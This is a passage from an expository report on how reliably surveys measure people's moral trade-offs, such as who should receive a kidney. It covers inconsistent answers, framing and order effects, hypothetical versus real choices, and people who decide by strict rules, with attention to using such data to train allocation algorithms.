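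The small gap the researchers found between people's agreement with themselves and their agreement with strangers understates the real difference. To compare different people, the researchers fitted each model to all of a person's sessions, but to compare a person with themselves, they fitted each model to only one session. More data makes a model more precise, which increases agreement.

The timing of sessions gives stronger evidence of real change. Noise should reduce agreement equally whether two sessions are two days apart or eight, whereas changing values should reduce it more as the gap grows. Keswani and colleagues found that models from sessions further apart agreed less, but only slightly (a correlation of −0.12). AI models that they trained on one session also tended to predict answers less well the later those answers were given, mainly for the least stable group. Some people's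 weights probably drifted, but most of the inconsistency over these two weeks could be noise around weights that stayed much the same.

Even so, one session is a poor basis for estimating an individual's trade-off rate, because two models of the same person can agree on most predictions while their trade-off rates differ greatly. In a simplified survey with only two attributes, both of which count in a patient's favour and vary equally widely, two linear models that agree on 80% of random pairs have trade-off rates that differ by a factor of almost four or more. At 89% agreement, the factor is still at least two. Neither kidney study reports how far anyone's trade-off rates changed.

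### How kidney choices compare with other surveys

Inconsistency of this size is normal in surveys, including those with no moral content. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) repeated eight published political science experiments on subjects such as climate agreements, housing developments, immigration and political candidates. Each respondent completed five tasks and then saw the first one again with the two options swapped. On average, 77% gave the same answer both times, ranging from 73% to 81% across the eight studies. Across all the team's surveys, none of the 9,472 respondents reported noticing a repeated question.

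Clayton and colleagues say their results are in line with earlier studies in other fields, including research on health care and a choice experiment with real economic incentives. Having something at stake does not seem to make people fully consistent. In a further survey, the team asked people to choose between political candidates and also asked them directly about the same issues, then repeated both about a week later. People were more consistent about what they favoured on each issue than about how to weigh the issues together. Their answers matched 79.5% of the time in the choice task and between 87% and 97% of the time on the direct questions.

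Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, collected 53 surveys of their own, most of which repeated a choice task after a few others. On average, 23% of respondents changed their answer. They also re-examined a 1948 panel study in Elmira, New York, which surveyed people about their vote twice, a month apart. Because some people dropped out, they could only calculate that between 11% and 33% changed their answer.

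Sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice some people to save others, are closer in content to the kidney question. According to Boerstler and colleagues, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) found in *How stable are moral judgments?* that 8–20% of participants changed sides when asked again, a retest agreement of 80–92%. Answers to moral questions therefore do not seem unusually unstable.

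| What people answered | Time between answers | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|
| easy kidney pairs, second study (Boerstler and colleagues) | minutes to two weeks | 98–99%, converted |
| controversial kidney pairs, second study (Boerstler and colleagues) | minutes to two weeks | about 80%, converted |
| six kidney pairs (Keswani and colleagues) | minutes to two weeks | roughly 70–90%, converted |
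| eight political science experiments (Clayton and colleagues) | minutes | 73–81% |
| choice between candidates (Clayton and colleagues) | one week | 80% |
| direct political questions (Clayton and colleagues) | one week | 87–97% |
| vote in 1948 (Jenke and King) | one month | 67–89% |

The choice tasks in the table all had two options, so random clicking would produce 50% agreement. With three options it would produce 33%, so a survey with more options can show less agreement even if its respondents are just as consistent. In the least stable question Jenke and King tested, people placed themselves on a seven-point scale about environmental regulation, and 53% changed their answer.

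When people chose between the same political options twice, their answers matched about as often after a week as after a few minutes. If people had been changing their minds gradually, agreement should have fallen with the longer gap.

Group results can be reproducible even when individual answers are not. Clayton and colleagues compared 170 effects from the original eight experiments with the same effects in new samples. In the typical study, the correlation was 0.9, although about a quarter of respondents gave a different answer when they repeated a task. Random changes in both directions largely cancel out in a big sample. But the errors also make effects look smaller than they are in both the original and the replication, so a successful replication does not show that the estimated size of an effect is correct.

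### Correcting for inconsistent answers

Clayton and colleagues propose a simple correction for this shrinkage. They assume that each person has a fixed preference in every task but reports the opposite with some probability e. Two answers to the same task match if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

This is the conversion formula from above, with the error rate e in place of 1 − s. Researchers who have measured agreement can solve it for the error rate:

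e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If 75% of answers match, the error rate is about 15%. This is lower than the 25% of answers that changed, because one wrong answer in a pair is enough to cause a mismatch.

Suppose that 70% of people truly prefer a patient with a dependant in some comparison, and 50% would prefer the same patient without one. The true effect of the dependant is 20 percentage points. With an error rate of 15%, 64% choose the patient with a dependant, because 85% of the 70% choose as they intend and 15% of the other 30% choose that patient by mistake. The 50% stays at 50%, since errors in the two directions cancel. The measured effect is therefore 14 points, or 70% of the true one. In general, an error rate of e multiplies every AMCE by 1 − 2e, so dividing the measured AMCE by 1 − 2e recovers the true one.

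Researchers can measure how often people give the same answer twice by adding one task, a repeat of the first, at the end of the survey. For older data without a repeat, Clayton and colleagues compare pairs of tasks that the same person answered, plot how often the answers match against how many attributes differ between the tasks, and extend the line to zero differences. In all eight studies, this estimate was close to the rate measured with a real repeat.

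The correction matters most for comparisons between groups, because some groups answer less consistently than others. In these surveys, those groups were often younger, non-white and male respondents. When the researchers corrected each group separately, about 82% of the differences between groups grew, 12% shrank and 5% changed sign. In one study of immigration, women and men seemed to differ by four percentage points in how they judged immigrants who had previously entered without authorisation. After the correction, the difference was half a point and no longer distinguishable from zero.

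Within a single group, the correction leaves every trade-off rate unchanged, because a common factor cancels out.

### Errors cluster on hard choices

The correction works even if some people make more errors than others, as long as error rates are unrelated to which option people prefer. Clayton and colleagues support this assumption with evidence that reliability hardly depends on the content of the task. They tested all 48 possible pairs in an experiment on news articles, in two separate samples. If some pairs were harder to answer consistently, the same ones should have stood out in both samples. The two sets of results had a correlation of only 0.23, which could be chance. But with about 50 answers per pair in one sample and 100 in the other, the estimates were too imprecise to rule out moderate differences between pairs.

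In their supplement, Clayton and colleagues report a case where the content of a choice did affect how often people repeated their answer. Respondents chose between two candidates without party labels, then answered the same question a week later. Their answers matched 78–82% of the time when one candidate held only liberal positions and the other only conservative ones, but 66–73% of the time when both held a mixture. Clayton and colleagues regard such mixtures as unrealistic in American elections, where candidates seldom depart from their party's positions. In kidney allocation, however, a patient with more dependants can easily have fewer years of life to gain, and researchers want to study how people weigh such conflicts.

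The kidney data are more direct evidence against a constant error rate. If we count every departure from a person's usual answer as an error, the rate in the second study by Boerstler and colleagues was at most 1% on easy pairs and 12–14% on controversial ones. Error rates are also likely to depend on what people prefer. When one patient has a large advantage, the few participants who favour the other patient will mostly have a weak preference, so they will contradict themselves more often than the majority.

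This can distort a trade-off rate. Suppose half the tasks in a survey are easy, with an error rate of 1%, and half are controversial, with an error rate of 14%. If researchers repeat a random task, 87% of answers match, so they infer an error rate of 7% and multiply every effect by 1.16 to correct for it. But errors have reduced effects by 2% in the easy tasks and 28% in the controversial ones. If past crimes change choices only in the easy tasks and dependants only in the controversial ones, and their true effects are equal, crimes will still seem to matter 36% more than dependants after the correction, because it multiplies both effects by the same number.

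Researchers could reduce the problem by repeating several tasks of different difficulty and estimating an error rate for each level of difficulty. Clayton and colleagues offer a version that estimates a separate rate for every pair of profiles, but it needs far more respondents. It would suit a kidney study with a few carefully chosen pairs better than one that draws its pairs from millions.

### Mistakes or part of the decision

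Whether researchers should use the correction depends on why people change their answers. If people have a fixed preference and sometimes click on the wrong patient, the correction recovers that preference. In a random utility model, a person who scores two patients almost equally has no fixed answer to recover, and choosing one of them 62% of the time accurately reflects the small gap between the scores. Clayton and colleagues accept in their supplement that researchers should not use the correction if people choose this way and make no other errors.

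They reject this possibility for most surveys, partly because experiments show that people often violate expected utility theory. This is weak evidence against random utility, because expected utility theory is about choices between risky prospects. People can violate it and still choose between two described patients according to a score with some random noise.

Jenke and King argue that much of the inconsistency comes from randomness in how people decide, rather than from a flaw in the survey or a lack of real preferences. King also co-wrote the correction. To test their explanation, Jenke and King tried to remove uncertainty about what respondents should prefer. In one survey, they told people that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and for the country, and Candidate B had a one in four chance. Respondents knew nothing else, and voted for four separate offices.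 Anyone who wanted the best chance of a good result should have chosen A every time, but 45% did not. Across eight such surveys with different designs, about half of respondents did not follow the best strategy.

The researchers connect this with probability matching, a habit that psychologists have found in people and many other animals. Someone who matches probabilities and thinks there is a 75% chance that A is better will choose A about 75% of the time. If she answers the same question twice, her answers will differ 37.5% of the time, even though her belief stays the same.

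These experiments show that many people don't always pick the better option, but they don't show that people pick at random. A person who votes for A in three offices and B in the fourth may be spreading her risk deliberately, and might do the same tomorrow. In another of the eight surveys, respondents could divide ten votes between two candidates, and someone who gives seven votes to A would count as random even if she always gives seven. The surveys also told respondents the odds. A participant choosing between two kidney patients has no odds to match, and Jenke and King do not show that people use the same process there.

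They also found that people remain inconsistent even under good conditions. When they limited respondents to two seconds per task, about half changed their answer, the rate expected if they had chosen at random. With six seconds, 26% did. In surveys without a time limit, the rate levelled off at about 22% for people who took ten seconds or more. Respondents who said they had been very preoccupied before the survey changed their answer 13 percentage points more often than those who had not been preoccupied at all. Better wording of the questions made no clear difference.

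In Jenke and King's (2026) supplementary appendix, about 20% of respondents changed their answer even when the two candidates differed on all six attributes, and people changed more often when the candidates shared more attributes. Jenke and King argue that random utility cannot explain this 20%, because it predicts almost no changes when a choice is lopsided. But a choice between candidates who differ on every attribute can still be close. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, some pairs of patients differed on every attribute, with four in favour of each, and people changed their answers on these more often than on pairs where one patient had a seven-to-one advantage.

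When a kidney choice was lopsided, participants in the second study by Boerstler and colleagues changed their answer at most 1% of the time. That fits random utility well and leaves little room for randomness that is independent of the options, at least among people willing to return for many sessions. A changed answer in these studies therefore often reflects the choice itself. A participant who picks Patient A in 11 out of 20 repetitions probably sees little difference between the patients, whereas someone who picks A all 20 times has a clear view. A survey that asks only once can record the same answer for both participants.

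## How wording, order and setting change the answers

People also change their answers when a researcher rewords the question. Suppose a survey first says that Patient A would gain ten years of life with the kidney, and later says that Patient A would lose ten years without it. The facts are the same, so someone who weighs only the facts should choose the same patient both times. A framing effect occurs if the new wording alone makes her choose the other patient.

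### When a changed answer is a mistake

When a person's answer changes between two descriptions of a choice, the change reveals a mistake only if the descriptions are equivalent in every morally relevant way. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) argue in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* that conflicting answers to such descriptions cannot both be correct, even if nobody can tell which one is wrong.

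Rewording a question often changes something that participants may consider morally relevant. "Give the kidney to Patient B" and "take the kidney back from Patient A and give it to Patient B" lead to the same transplant, but the second implies that someone had already promised the kidney to A. Many people also think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. A participant who favours B in one version and A in the other may be applying that distinction consistently. A utilitarian, who judges acts only by their outcomes, would reject the distinction, but a survey cannot settle that dispute. Researchers can more safely treat different answers as a sign of unreliability when they change only details that almost everyone considers irrelevant, such as which patient appears on the left.

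About a quarter of people give a different answer when asked the same question twice, so if 30% switch after a rewording, the wording may account for only a few of those switches. Researchers can ask a control group the original question twice and subtract its switching rate, or they can show each wording to a separate group and compare the percentages. In the second design, random switching is about equally common in both groups, so it cannot create a difference between them.

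How a framing effect changes the fitted weights depends mainly on what it acts on. A habit of choosing the patient on the left adds a constant to that patient's score, which balances out across choices if the computer places patients at random. A wording that makes life-years seem more important changes the weight on life-years. In the earlier worked example, one dependant was worth five life-years. If wording that mentions losing years doubled the weight of a year, the same people would appear to trade one dependant for two and a half life-years.

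### Saving lives or losing them

The best-known framing experiment is Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem from 1981. Participants chose between two programmes to combat a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one in three chance of saving all 600 and would otherwise save nobody. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while under the second there was a one in three chance that nobody would die, and otherwise all 600 would. Both groups were offered the same outcomes, but 72% chose the certain programme when the text mentioned people saved and only 22% when it mentioned deaths.

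McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments, with almost 50,000 participants, that described moral scenarios in positive or negative terms. In experiments that gave each group one wording, the groups' answers differed by an average of 0.50 standard deviations. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the journals, and when the researchers filled in 93 hypothetical missing results, the average fell to 0.22. That figure is only a rough estimate, because the correction assumes the missing studies were done but not published, and because the effects varied a lot between studies.

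If people are otherwise evenly divided, an effect of 0.22 means about 55% choose an option under one wording and 45% under the other. For an effect of 0.50, the figures are about 61% and 39%. A logit model can express these shifts in the same units as a moral weight. In the worked example, the smaller shift equals about four life-years and the larger about nine, so even the smaller, corrected effect is nearly as large as the weight of a dependant.

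These figures do not apply directly to kidney surveys. Of the 243 effects that McDonald and colleagues compared by scenario, 207 came from the disease problem or a modified version of it. In these problems, people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, so the wording may change how they feel about risk without changing how much they value lives. Some participants may also read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". The researchers could not test whether the gamble matters, because too few studies left it out. Participants in these experiments judged single scenarios, which do not yield a trade-off rate.

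A good translation changes a dilemma's wording but keeps its meaning. In *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) combined results from 9,672 people and found that answers were somewhat more utilitarian when people read a dilemma in a foreign language, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. The effect was 0.32 in personal dilemmas, which usually involve harming someone directly, but only 0.11, and not reliably different from zero, in impersonal ones. Hypothetical kidney allocation is closer to the impersonal kind, but developers who collect moral judgments in many countries should still record whether people answered in their first language.

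### Order and layout

Choice experiments provide better evidence about order than about wording. In three surveys, Clayton and colleagues repeated a choice task and decided at random whether to swap the left and right profiles. Answers matched 86–89% of the time when the profiles stayed in place and 83–87% when they were swapped. Swapping sides caused an extra 2–3% of people to change their answer, far fewer than the 11–14% who changed it anyway. The team also found signs of a left–right effect, apparently small, in most of the eight political experiments it had replicated.

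The order of the attributes might matter more, since a tired participant may read only the top of the list. Rudolph, Freitag and Thurner (2024), in *Ordering Effects versus Cognitive Burden*, tested this with 6,617 people and nine attributes. Some respondents saw the attributes in random order, some saw related attributes grouped together, and some saw the ones the researchers considered most important first. Moving these attributes to the top did not give them more weight, and the time people took did not change either. Rudolph and colleagues limit this conclusion to the subject they studied. They also compared averages, so some individuals may still have responded to the order.

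Most evidence on the order of cases comes from single dilemmas. According to McDonald and colleagues, several studies since 1996 have found that people judge the same scenarios differently when they read them in a different order. The meta-analysis did not include these studies, so it gives no average effect of order. In a choice experiment, a participant who has just favoured younger patients in five tasks might choose an older patient in the sixth to even things out. Shuffling the tasks stops this from favouring any particular pair, but the model still treats her sixth answer as a judgment about those two patients alone.

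### Acting, and the form of the numbers

Many moral scenarios have a default, an outcome that occurs if nobody intervenes. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley kills five people unless someone diverts it towards one. A person who refuses to divert it may object to killing, give the lives little weight or not want to be responsible, and the answer alone does not distinguish these reasons. Because the Moral Machine treated swerving as an attribute, its designers could estimate the effect of acting separately from the effect of who died. A kidney survey could do the same by stating in some tasks that one patient is already next in line.

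Accurate descriptions of the same numerical benefit can also sound very different. Suppose a treatment raises the share of patients alive after five years from 80% to 90%. A survey could truthfully say that it saves ten people in every hundred, raises the survival rate by an eighth, or halves the risk of death. "Halves the risk" sounds the most impressive but is the least informative, since it would also be true of a fall from 2% to 1%. A participant who reacts differently to that wording may be guessing at the starting level. The descriptions are equivalent only if the survey also gives that level.

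The way a total is drawn can influence choices when the options are otherwise the same. In *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* (2025), participants chose which of two equally large groups of hostages to save, based on pictures that arranged the groups in different numbers of clusters. Participants who received no feedback tended to save the group drawn as more clusters. This study also used a single scenario, and it used pictures rather than percentages. The disease problem doesn't compare totals with percentages either, because it switches between positive and negative wording while keeping the same mixture of totals and chances.

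### Which attributes, and over what range

A logit model avoids the AMCE's dependence on the range of life-years, but its estimates will still depend on that range if people adapt their judgments to it. Ten extra years may seem like more in a survey where the largest difference is ten years than in one where it is 30.

In the worked example, a ten-year difference contributes 1.0 to the score. Suppose life-years differ by up to 30 in a second survey, and its participants give the full 30 years the same importance that the first group gave ten. The fitted weight per year then falls from 0.10 to 0.03, and the trade-off rate rises from five life-years per dependant to fifteen. Researchers could detect this effect by randomly assigning people to a narrow or a wide range and comparing the weight per year. The kidney studies described earlier each gave all their participants the same set of levels,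 so researchers cannot tell from the data how much the range affected the weights.

Leaving an attribute out of a survey can distort the weights of the attributes that remain. If a survey mentions child dependants but not age, participants may assume that a patient with young children is young. Part of the weight for dependants is then a weight for youth, and the weight for dependants should shrink once the survey states everyone's age. But adding attributes makes the tables longer, and eye-tracking shows that people look at a smaller fraction of the cells in longer tables, so they may leave more of the information unread.

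### What should a person do, and what should an AI do?

Most moral surveys leave open who is making the decision, or assume that it is a human. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested whether this matters. They told 1,002 US adults about a runaway mine train that would kill the four miners on board. The decision-maker could divert it to a side track, where it would kill one other miner. Each participant read one of four versions. In three of them, the decision-maker was a repairman, a robot, or a robot described as programmed by the company's engineers. In the fourth, the robot was still at the switch, but participants judged how the engineers should program it.

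| Whose decision participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| the repairman | 71% | 73% |
| the robot | 71% | 79% |
| the robot, described as programmed by engineers | 62% | 68% |
| the engineers programming the robot | 63% | 65% |

Participants did not judge the repairman and the robot significantly differently, but with about 250 people per version, the results are compatible with anything from no difference to 13 percentage points more support for diversion by the robot. The clearest difference appeared when the text mentioned the engineers. The share of participants who said the engineers should program the robot to divert the train was 13 points lower than the share who said the robot should divert it when the engineers were not mentioned. The gap between the engineers and the repairman was 8 points and could be due to chance.

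Chen and Xie offer two explanations. Programming a robot turns one tragic choice into a rule for all similar cases, and people may hold rules to a stricter standard. People may also object to letting a machine make such decisions at all. In the written comments, objections to a robot as a moral decision-maker were most common, at 12%, when participants judged the programmed robot. Chen and Xie used a language model to sort the comments and treat this result as tentative.

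The change in answers isn't a mistake under either explanation, because people can reasonably judge a rule covering thousands of cases differently from a single decision. A developer therefore has to choose which question to ask: what a person should do, what an AI should do, or what people should build an AI to do. If the answers differ, each question needs its own dataset. A developer who trains an allocation algorithm on judgments about individual doctors assumes that the answers are the same.

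People may want an AI to allocate kidneys differently from a human. Chen and Xie cite research by Kneer and Viehoff on scarce resources, in which participants were more likely to want an AI than a human to put fairness before the greatest total benefit. The train experiment cannot show how such a preference would affect a trade-off rate, because it always set four lives against one. Participants who refused to divert the train might have agreed if doing so would save forty lives, or they might have refused regardless of the number.

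Answers also depended on whether the question was about what is permissible or what should happen. Of the 1,002 participants, 89 said that diverting the train was impermissible but should happen anyway, and 43 said that it was permissible but should not happen. For about 13% of these people, data on what is permissible will therefore differ from data on what should happen, even in the same case.

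### Hypothetical stakes and real conduct

Choices in a survey about who should get a kidney don't affect who gets one. This lack of real consequences is part of the setting, and it may change the answers as much as any wording does. Researchers can test for this by comparing survey answers with real conduct, but few real moral choices resemble a survey closely enough.

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, staged a trolley-style dilemma in a laboratory. They told 192 students that a machine was about to give five mice a very painful electric shock, and that pressing a button within 20 seconds would redirect the shock to a single mouse in another cage. No mice were shocked. Of another 83 students who only read about the situation, 34% said they would not press the button, compared with 16% who did not press it in the laboratory.

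The groups differed in more than the stakes. Students in the laboratory also had a running clock and an experimenter in the room. On average, they put the chance that the shocks were fake at 55%. The direction of the effect may not generalise, since Gold, Colman and Pulford (2014) found the opposite difference between real and hypothetical choices when they used a real dilemma about which children in a Ugandan orphanage would lose a meal.

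The students had also judged ten hypothetical dilemmas beforehand. Those who gave more utilitarian answers were more likely to say they would press the button in the written mouse dilemma, but not significantly more likely to press it in the laboratory. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas are of little use for predicting behaviour. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) defended this conclusion against critics. They calculated that the laboratory study had at least a 97% chance of detecting a link as strong as the one in the written version.

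The study did not find a link between utilitarian answers and pressing the button in the laboratory, but it did not rule out one as strong as in the written dilemma. Each extra point on the five-point scale of utilitarian answers multiplied the odds of choosing to press the button by 2.14 in the written dilemma and by 1.35 in the laboratory. The uncertainty range for the laboratory figure is about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes 2.14.

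In a later and larger experiment, reported in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants decided whether a real, painful shock would go to two people or to a third person instead. Their earlier answers to hypothetical dilemmas did predict these choices, moderately well according to the paper's abstract, though Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

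Participants in that experiment faced the same choice twice, and about a third of them switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Switching was reasonable because the facts had changed: they had now watched the first shocks. Others gave reasons that fit neither counting victims nor refusing to harm. One said that the two people sitting together at least had each other. A survey that listed only the number of victims would miss this reason.

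Setting may also influence stated and real choices differently. *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports that people are less willing to sacrifice someone who feels physically close to them. But in the experiment with real shocks, physical distance did not significantly affect what participants did.

These experiments compare single decisions, so they cannot show whether a survey recovers the right weights. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) tests this against real votes on citizenship. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities voted by secret ballot on whether to give individual immigrants citizenship, and voters received a leaflet describing each applicant. In 2014 the researchers showed invented applicants, described by the same seven attributes,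 to a random sample of 1,979 citizens from these municipalities, then compared the effect of each attribute in the survey with its effect in the old votes.

| Survey design | Average error (percentage points) | Largest error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| two applicants in a table, each accepted or rejected | 2 | 9 |
| two applicants described in text, each accepted or rejected | 3 | 15 |
| two applicants in a table, respondent must choose one | 4 | 21 |
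| one applicant described in text | 4 | 17 |
| one applicant in a table | 5 | 19 |
| students and university staff, two applicants, must choose one | 7 | 28 |

In the real votes, origin mattered most. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15–19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. Surveys that showed two applicants side by side found a similar penalty, even though respondents might have wanted to hide their bias. The design most like the leaflets, a single applicant described in a paragraph, largely failed to detect the penalty. This was probably because respondents weren't paying attention, since 72% of those given that design accepted every applicant they saw.

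A survey's average error can be small even when the trade-off rate it implies is badly wrong. Respondents who had to choose one of two applicants gave those born in Switzerland an advantage of about 21 points, roughly as large as the penalty for Turkish origin. In the real votes, length of residence hardly mattered, and voters judged each applicant separately. Kidney surveys also force a choice, but there the format matches the decision, because one kidney cannot go to two patients.

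None of the designs predicted the overall level of rejection well. The best one predicted that 21% of the real applicants would be rejected, compared with 37% in the votes. This error may not matter for training an AI to rank cases, but it would matter for training one to decide whether a case is acceptable at all.

The Swiss comparison is the best evidence here that choice experiments can identify what influences people in a real decision with serious consequences for others. But those influences may conflict with people's moral values. The Swiss constitution prohibits discrimination by origin, and some voters who penalised Turkish applicants might have said, if asked directly, that origin should not matter. An AI trained on the most accurate of these surveys would still learn to penalise Turkish applicants.

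### Do framing effects mean there are no stable moral weights?

Framing effects have led some philosophers to doubt moral judgment more generally. McDonald and colleagues, one of whom had made this case before, argue that if equivalent descriptions produce conflicting judgments, some of those judgments are wrong. A process that often goes wrong in this way is unreliable, so people should not trust its results without independent support. This is an argument against the view that some moral judgments need no support from reasoning. McDonald and colleagues do not conclude that all moral judgments are unjustified.

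To conclude from wording effects that stable moral weights do not exist, one must also show that people have no lasting values and make them up when asked. The experiments with clusters of hostages test a version of this view. Participants learned from feedback to save the group drawn as either more or fewer clusters, and they kept following that rule after the feedback stopped. But in a second experiment, where the rule sometimes conflicted with saving more people, participants preferred to save more people. The researchers take these results as evidence that moral preferences are flexible. The results also suggest that the training did not erase the weight participants gave to at least one consideration, the number of lives.

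Defenders of moral judgment reply that the effects are modest. In an earlier meta-analysis, Demaree-Cotton (2016) concluded that framing leaves about 80% of moral intuitions unchanged. McDonald and colleagues object that she derived this figure from the difference between groups. Suppose 60% of one group choose an option, and 40% of another group choose it when it is worded differently. The 20-point difference means that at least 20% of people would change their answer, but the share could be much higher if some would switch in each direction. Researchers can measure how many people switch only by showing both wordings to the same people, and they need to control for people who would change their answer even if the wording stayed the same.

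Framing effects have replicated well. The Experimental Philosophy Blog contrasts them with priming effects, in which barely noticeable cues supposedly changed people's judgments. Priming effects have repeatedly failed to replicate. Psychologists once treated both as evidence that judgments are radically unstable. Priming is now in doubt, and framing effects, which average 0.22, are too small to support that conclusion alone.

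A framing effect of 0.22 standard deviations is large enough to reverse close choices. In the worked example, a patient whose score is 0.5 higher is chosen 62% of the time. A framing effect of this size against that patient reduces the share to about 52%, and a slightly larger one would reverse the majority. If the patient's score is 2 higher, the same effect reduces the share from 88% to 83%. Weights can therefore be stable despite framing effects of this size. A precise trade-off rate is harder to defend, because researchers estimate it by finding the point where two options are equally attractive, which is where wording has the most influence.

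### What researchers can correct

Randomising the order makes position effects cancel out on average, because each item is equally likely to appear in any position. But to estimate a trade-off rate from one person's answers, the researcher needs to record the layout of every task and include it in the model.

Averaging across wordings does not give a neutral exchange rate, because the result depends on how many versions of each kind the researcher happened to write. Suppose participants value one dependant at five life-years when the question is about years gained, and at two and a half when it is about years lost. Showing each version to half the participants gives a pooled rate of about 3.3. If the researcher adds a second version about years lost and splits participants equally among the three, the pooled rate falls to about 3.

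It is better to estimate the weights separately for each wording and report the range. This takes a larger sample, because with two wordings the difference between the two estimates of a weight is twice as uncertain as one estimate from the whole sample. If both wordings give between four and six life-years per dependant, an algorithm can decide the cases that come out the same across that range and leave the rest to a committee. If they give two and fifteen, the estimates are too far apart to justify building any rate into an algorithm.

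Some differences in how a question is asked are choices for researchers to make rather than errors to correct. If the data will guide an AI that allocates kidneys, participants should know that they are choosing a rule for an AI and how many patients it will affect. Researchers should also choose a range of life-years that suits the patients the algorithm will be used for. Other changes to the survey create their own complications. These changes include scripts that ask people to answer as if the stakes were real, softer wording for trades between lives and money, and a third option for people who cannot decide.

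## People who decide by rules instead of weighing

A weighted sum fits people who make compensatory decisions, in which enough of one attribute can make up for a loss in another. Someone who decides this way might choose a childless patient who would gain 20 years over a parent who would gain 10, but change her mind if the parent would gain 18. When people explain their kidney decisions, they often describe simpler rules. Some follow a lexicographic rule, such as giving the kidney to the patient who would gain more life-years and considering dependants only to break a tie. Others use thresholds, and may treat all patients who have waited more than five years alike or disregard a difference of two years as too small to matter. People also ignore attributes such as past crimes altogether, either because they think a hospital shouldn't consider them or because they stopped reading that row of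 the table. And some people tally, counting how many attributes favour each patient without considering by how much.

A person with a strict lexicographic rule that puts life-years first has no trade-off rate between life-years and dependants, because for her no number of dependants makes up for a single lost life-year. Fitting a model to her choices will usually produce a rate anyway.

### Fitting weights to a strict priority

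Suppose a participant always decides by life-years gained and uses the number of dependants only to break ties. This example uses the levels from the second kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, which were 0, 5, 10, 20 or 25 life-years gained and zero to three dependants.

The hardest choice for a weighted sum to match is between a patient with five extra life-years and a patient with three extra dependants. She chooses the extra years. The weighted sum does too if each dependant is worth less than 5/3, or about 1.7, life-years. Each dependant must also be worth more than zero for the sum to break ties as she does. Any value in that range reproduces every choice she could make in this survey.

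The upper limit depends on the spacing of the levels, not on her values. It would be a third of a life-year per dependant with levels one year apart, and 3.3 with levels ten years apart. In practice the range is often wider, because many participants never see the hardest pair. If a computer draws the levels at random, that pair appears in 1.5% of tasks, so about 40% of people who answer 60 tasks will never see it.

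Maximum likelihood does not pick a rate from this range. Because she never departs from her rule, larger weights always fit her choices better, and the estimates grow without limit. For example, if the software tries a weight of 0.10 for both a life-year and a dependant, it gives her choice of five years over three dependants a probability of 55%. Multiplying both weights by ten raises this to 88%, and multiplying by ten again raises it to almost 100%. The software may stop with an error or report huge weights with huge standard errors.

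A common remedy is to penalise large weights. If she has answered every possible pair and the penalty is very light, the fitted rate is 1.25 life-years per dependant. If the levels had been ten years apart, her fitted rate would have been 2.5.

Real participants make mistakes, which hide the problem. Suppose she departs from her rule at random in 5% of tasks. In a large survey with randomly drawn levels, the estimated weights become finite, at about 0.26 per life-year and 0.44 per dependant. Their ratio is 1.7 life-years per dependant, and with enough tasks its standard error would be small. The estimate looks like that of someone who trades one attribute for the other.

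Comparing the model's predicted percentages with her choices reveals the rule. When two patients differ only by one dependant, she chooses the one with the extra dependant 95% of the time, but the model predicts 61%. When one patient has five extra years and the other has three extra dependants, she chooses the extra years 95% of the time, but the model predicts an even split. Researchers who only count how often the model predicts her choice correctly would miss this, because the model favours the same patient as her rule in almost every task.

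Now suppose an algorithm uses the weights on a new case. Patient A would gain 10.5 years and has no dependants, while Patient B would gain 10 years and has three. A gets the kidney under her rule, but the model fitted to her noisy answers puts the chance of B being chosen at 76%. Any rate above a sixth of a life-year per dependant favours B, and such rates make up 90% of the range that fits her answers perfectly. She may not want to apply her rule to a gap of half a year, but she never faced one in the survey, so the answer comes from the model's formula.

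Flanigan and Si simulated people who settle difficult conflicts in ways that violate the learning algorithm's assumptions, for instance lexicographically, by deciding on the most important consideration and using the others only to break ties. They found large losses in accuracy on some measures and modest losses on others. The damage from a wrong assumption therefore depends on what the model is for.

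### Why rules are hard to detect

The simplest way to detect rule-following is to count, for each attribute, how often a participant chose the patient who was better on it, using only tasks in which the patients differed on that attribute. If the participant always did, researchers call the attribute dominant and the participant a non-trader. To detect ignored attributes, researchers use attribute non-attendance models, which allow an attribute's weight to be exactly zero for some participants and estimate how many. Latent class models sort participants into groups with separate weights, and a group with nearly all its weight on one attribute may consist of people who follow a rule.

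All these methods find a pattern in the choices, but people can produce the same pattern for different reasons. In the example, a participant who values a dependant at one life-year would also choose the patient with more life-years every time, because three dependants are worth three years to her and the smallest gap in the survey is five. She would trade if the survey included smaller gaps. Someone who is tired and reads only the life-years row would give the same answers. So would someone who refuses to trade because they think it is wrong to favour parents, rather than to save effort.

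It is easier to tell fatigue from principle when participants talk while they answer. Ryan, Watson and Entwistle (2009), in *Rationalising the 'irrational'*, used this technique to examine how well numerical tests in a health survey detect violations of utility theory. Healthcare Economist's *think aloud a tool for experimental economists* (2009) quotes one of their participants, who was unemployed and could not afford an option that cost £48. Cost mattered to this participant at first, but as the questions went on it "was coming out of the equation". A model fitted to the later answers would give cost little weight, even though the participant had very little money.

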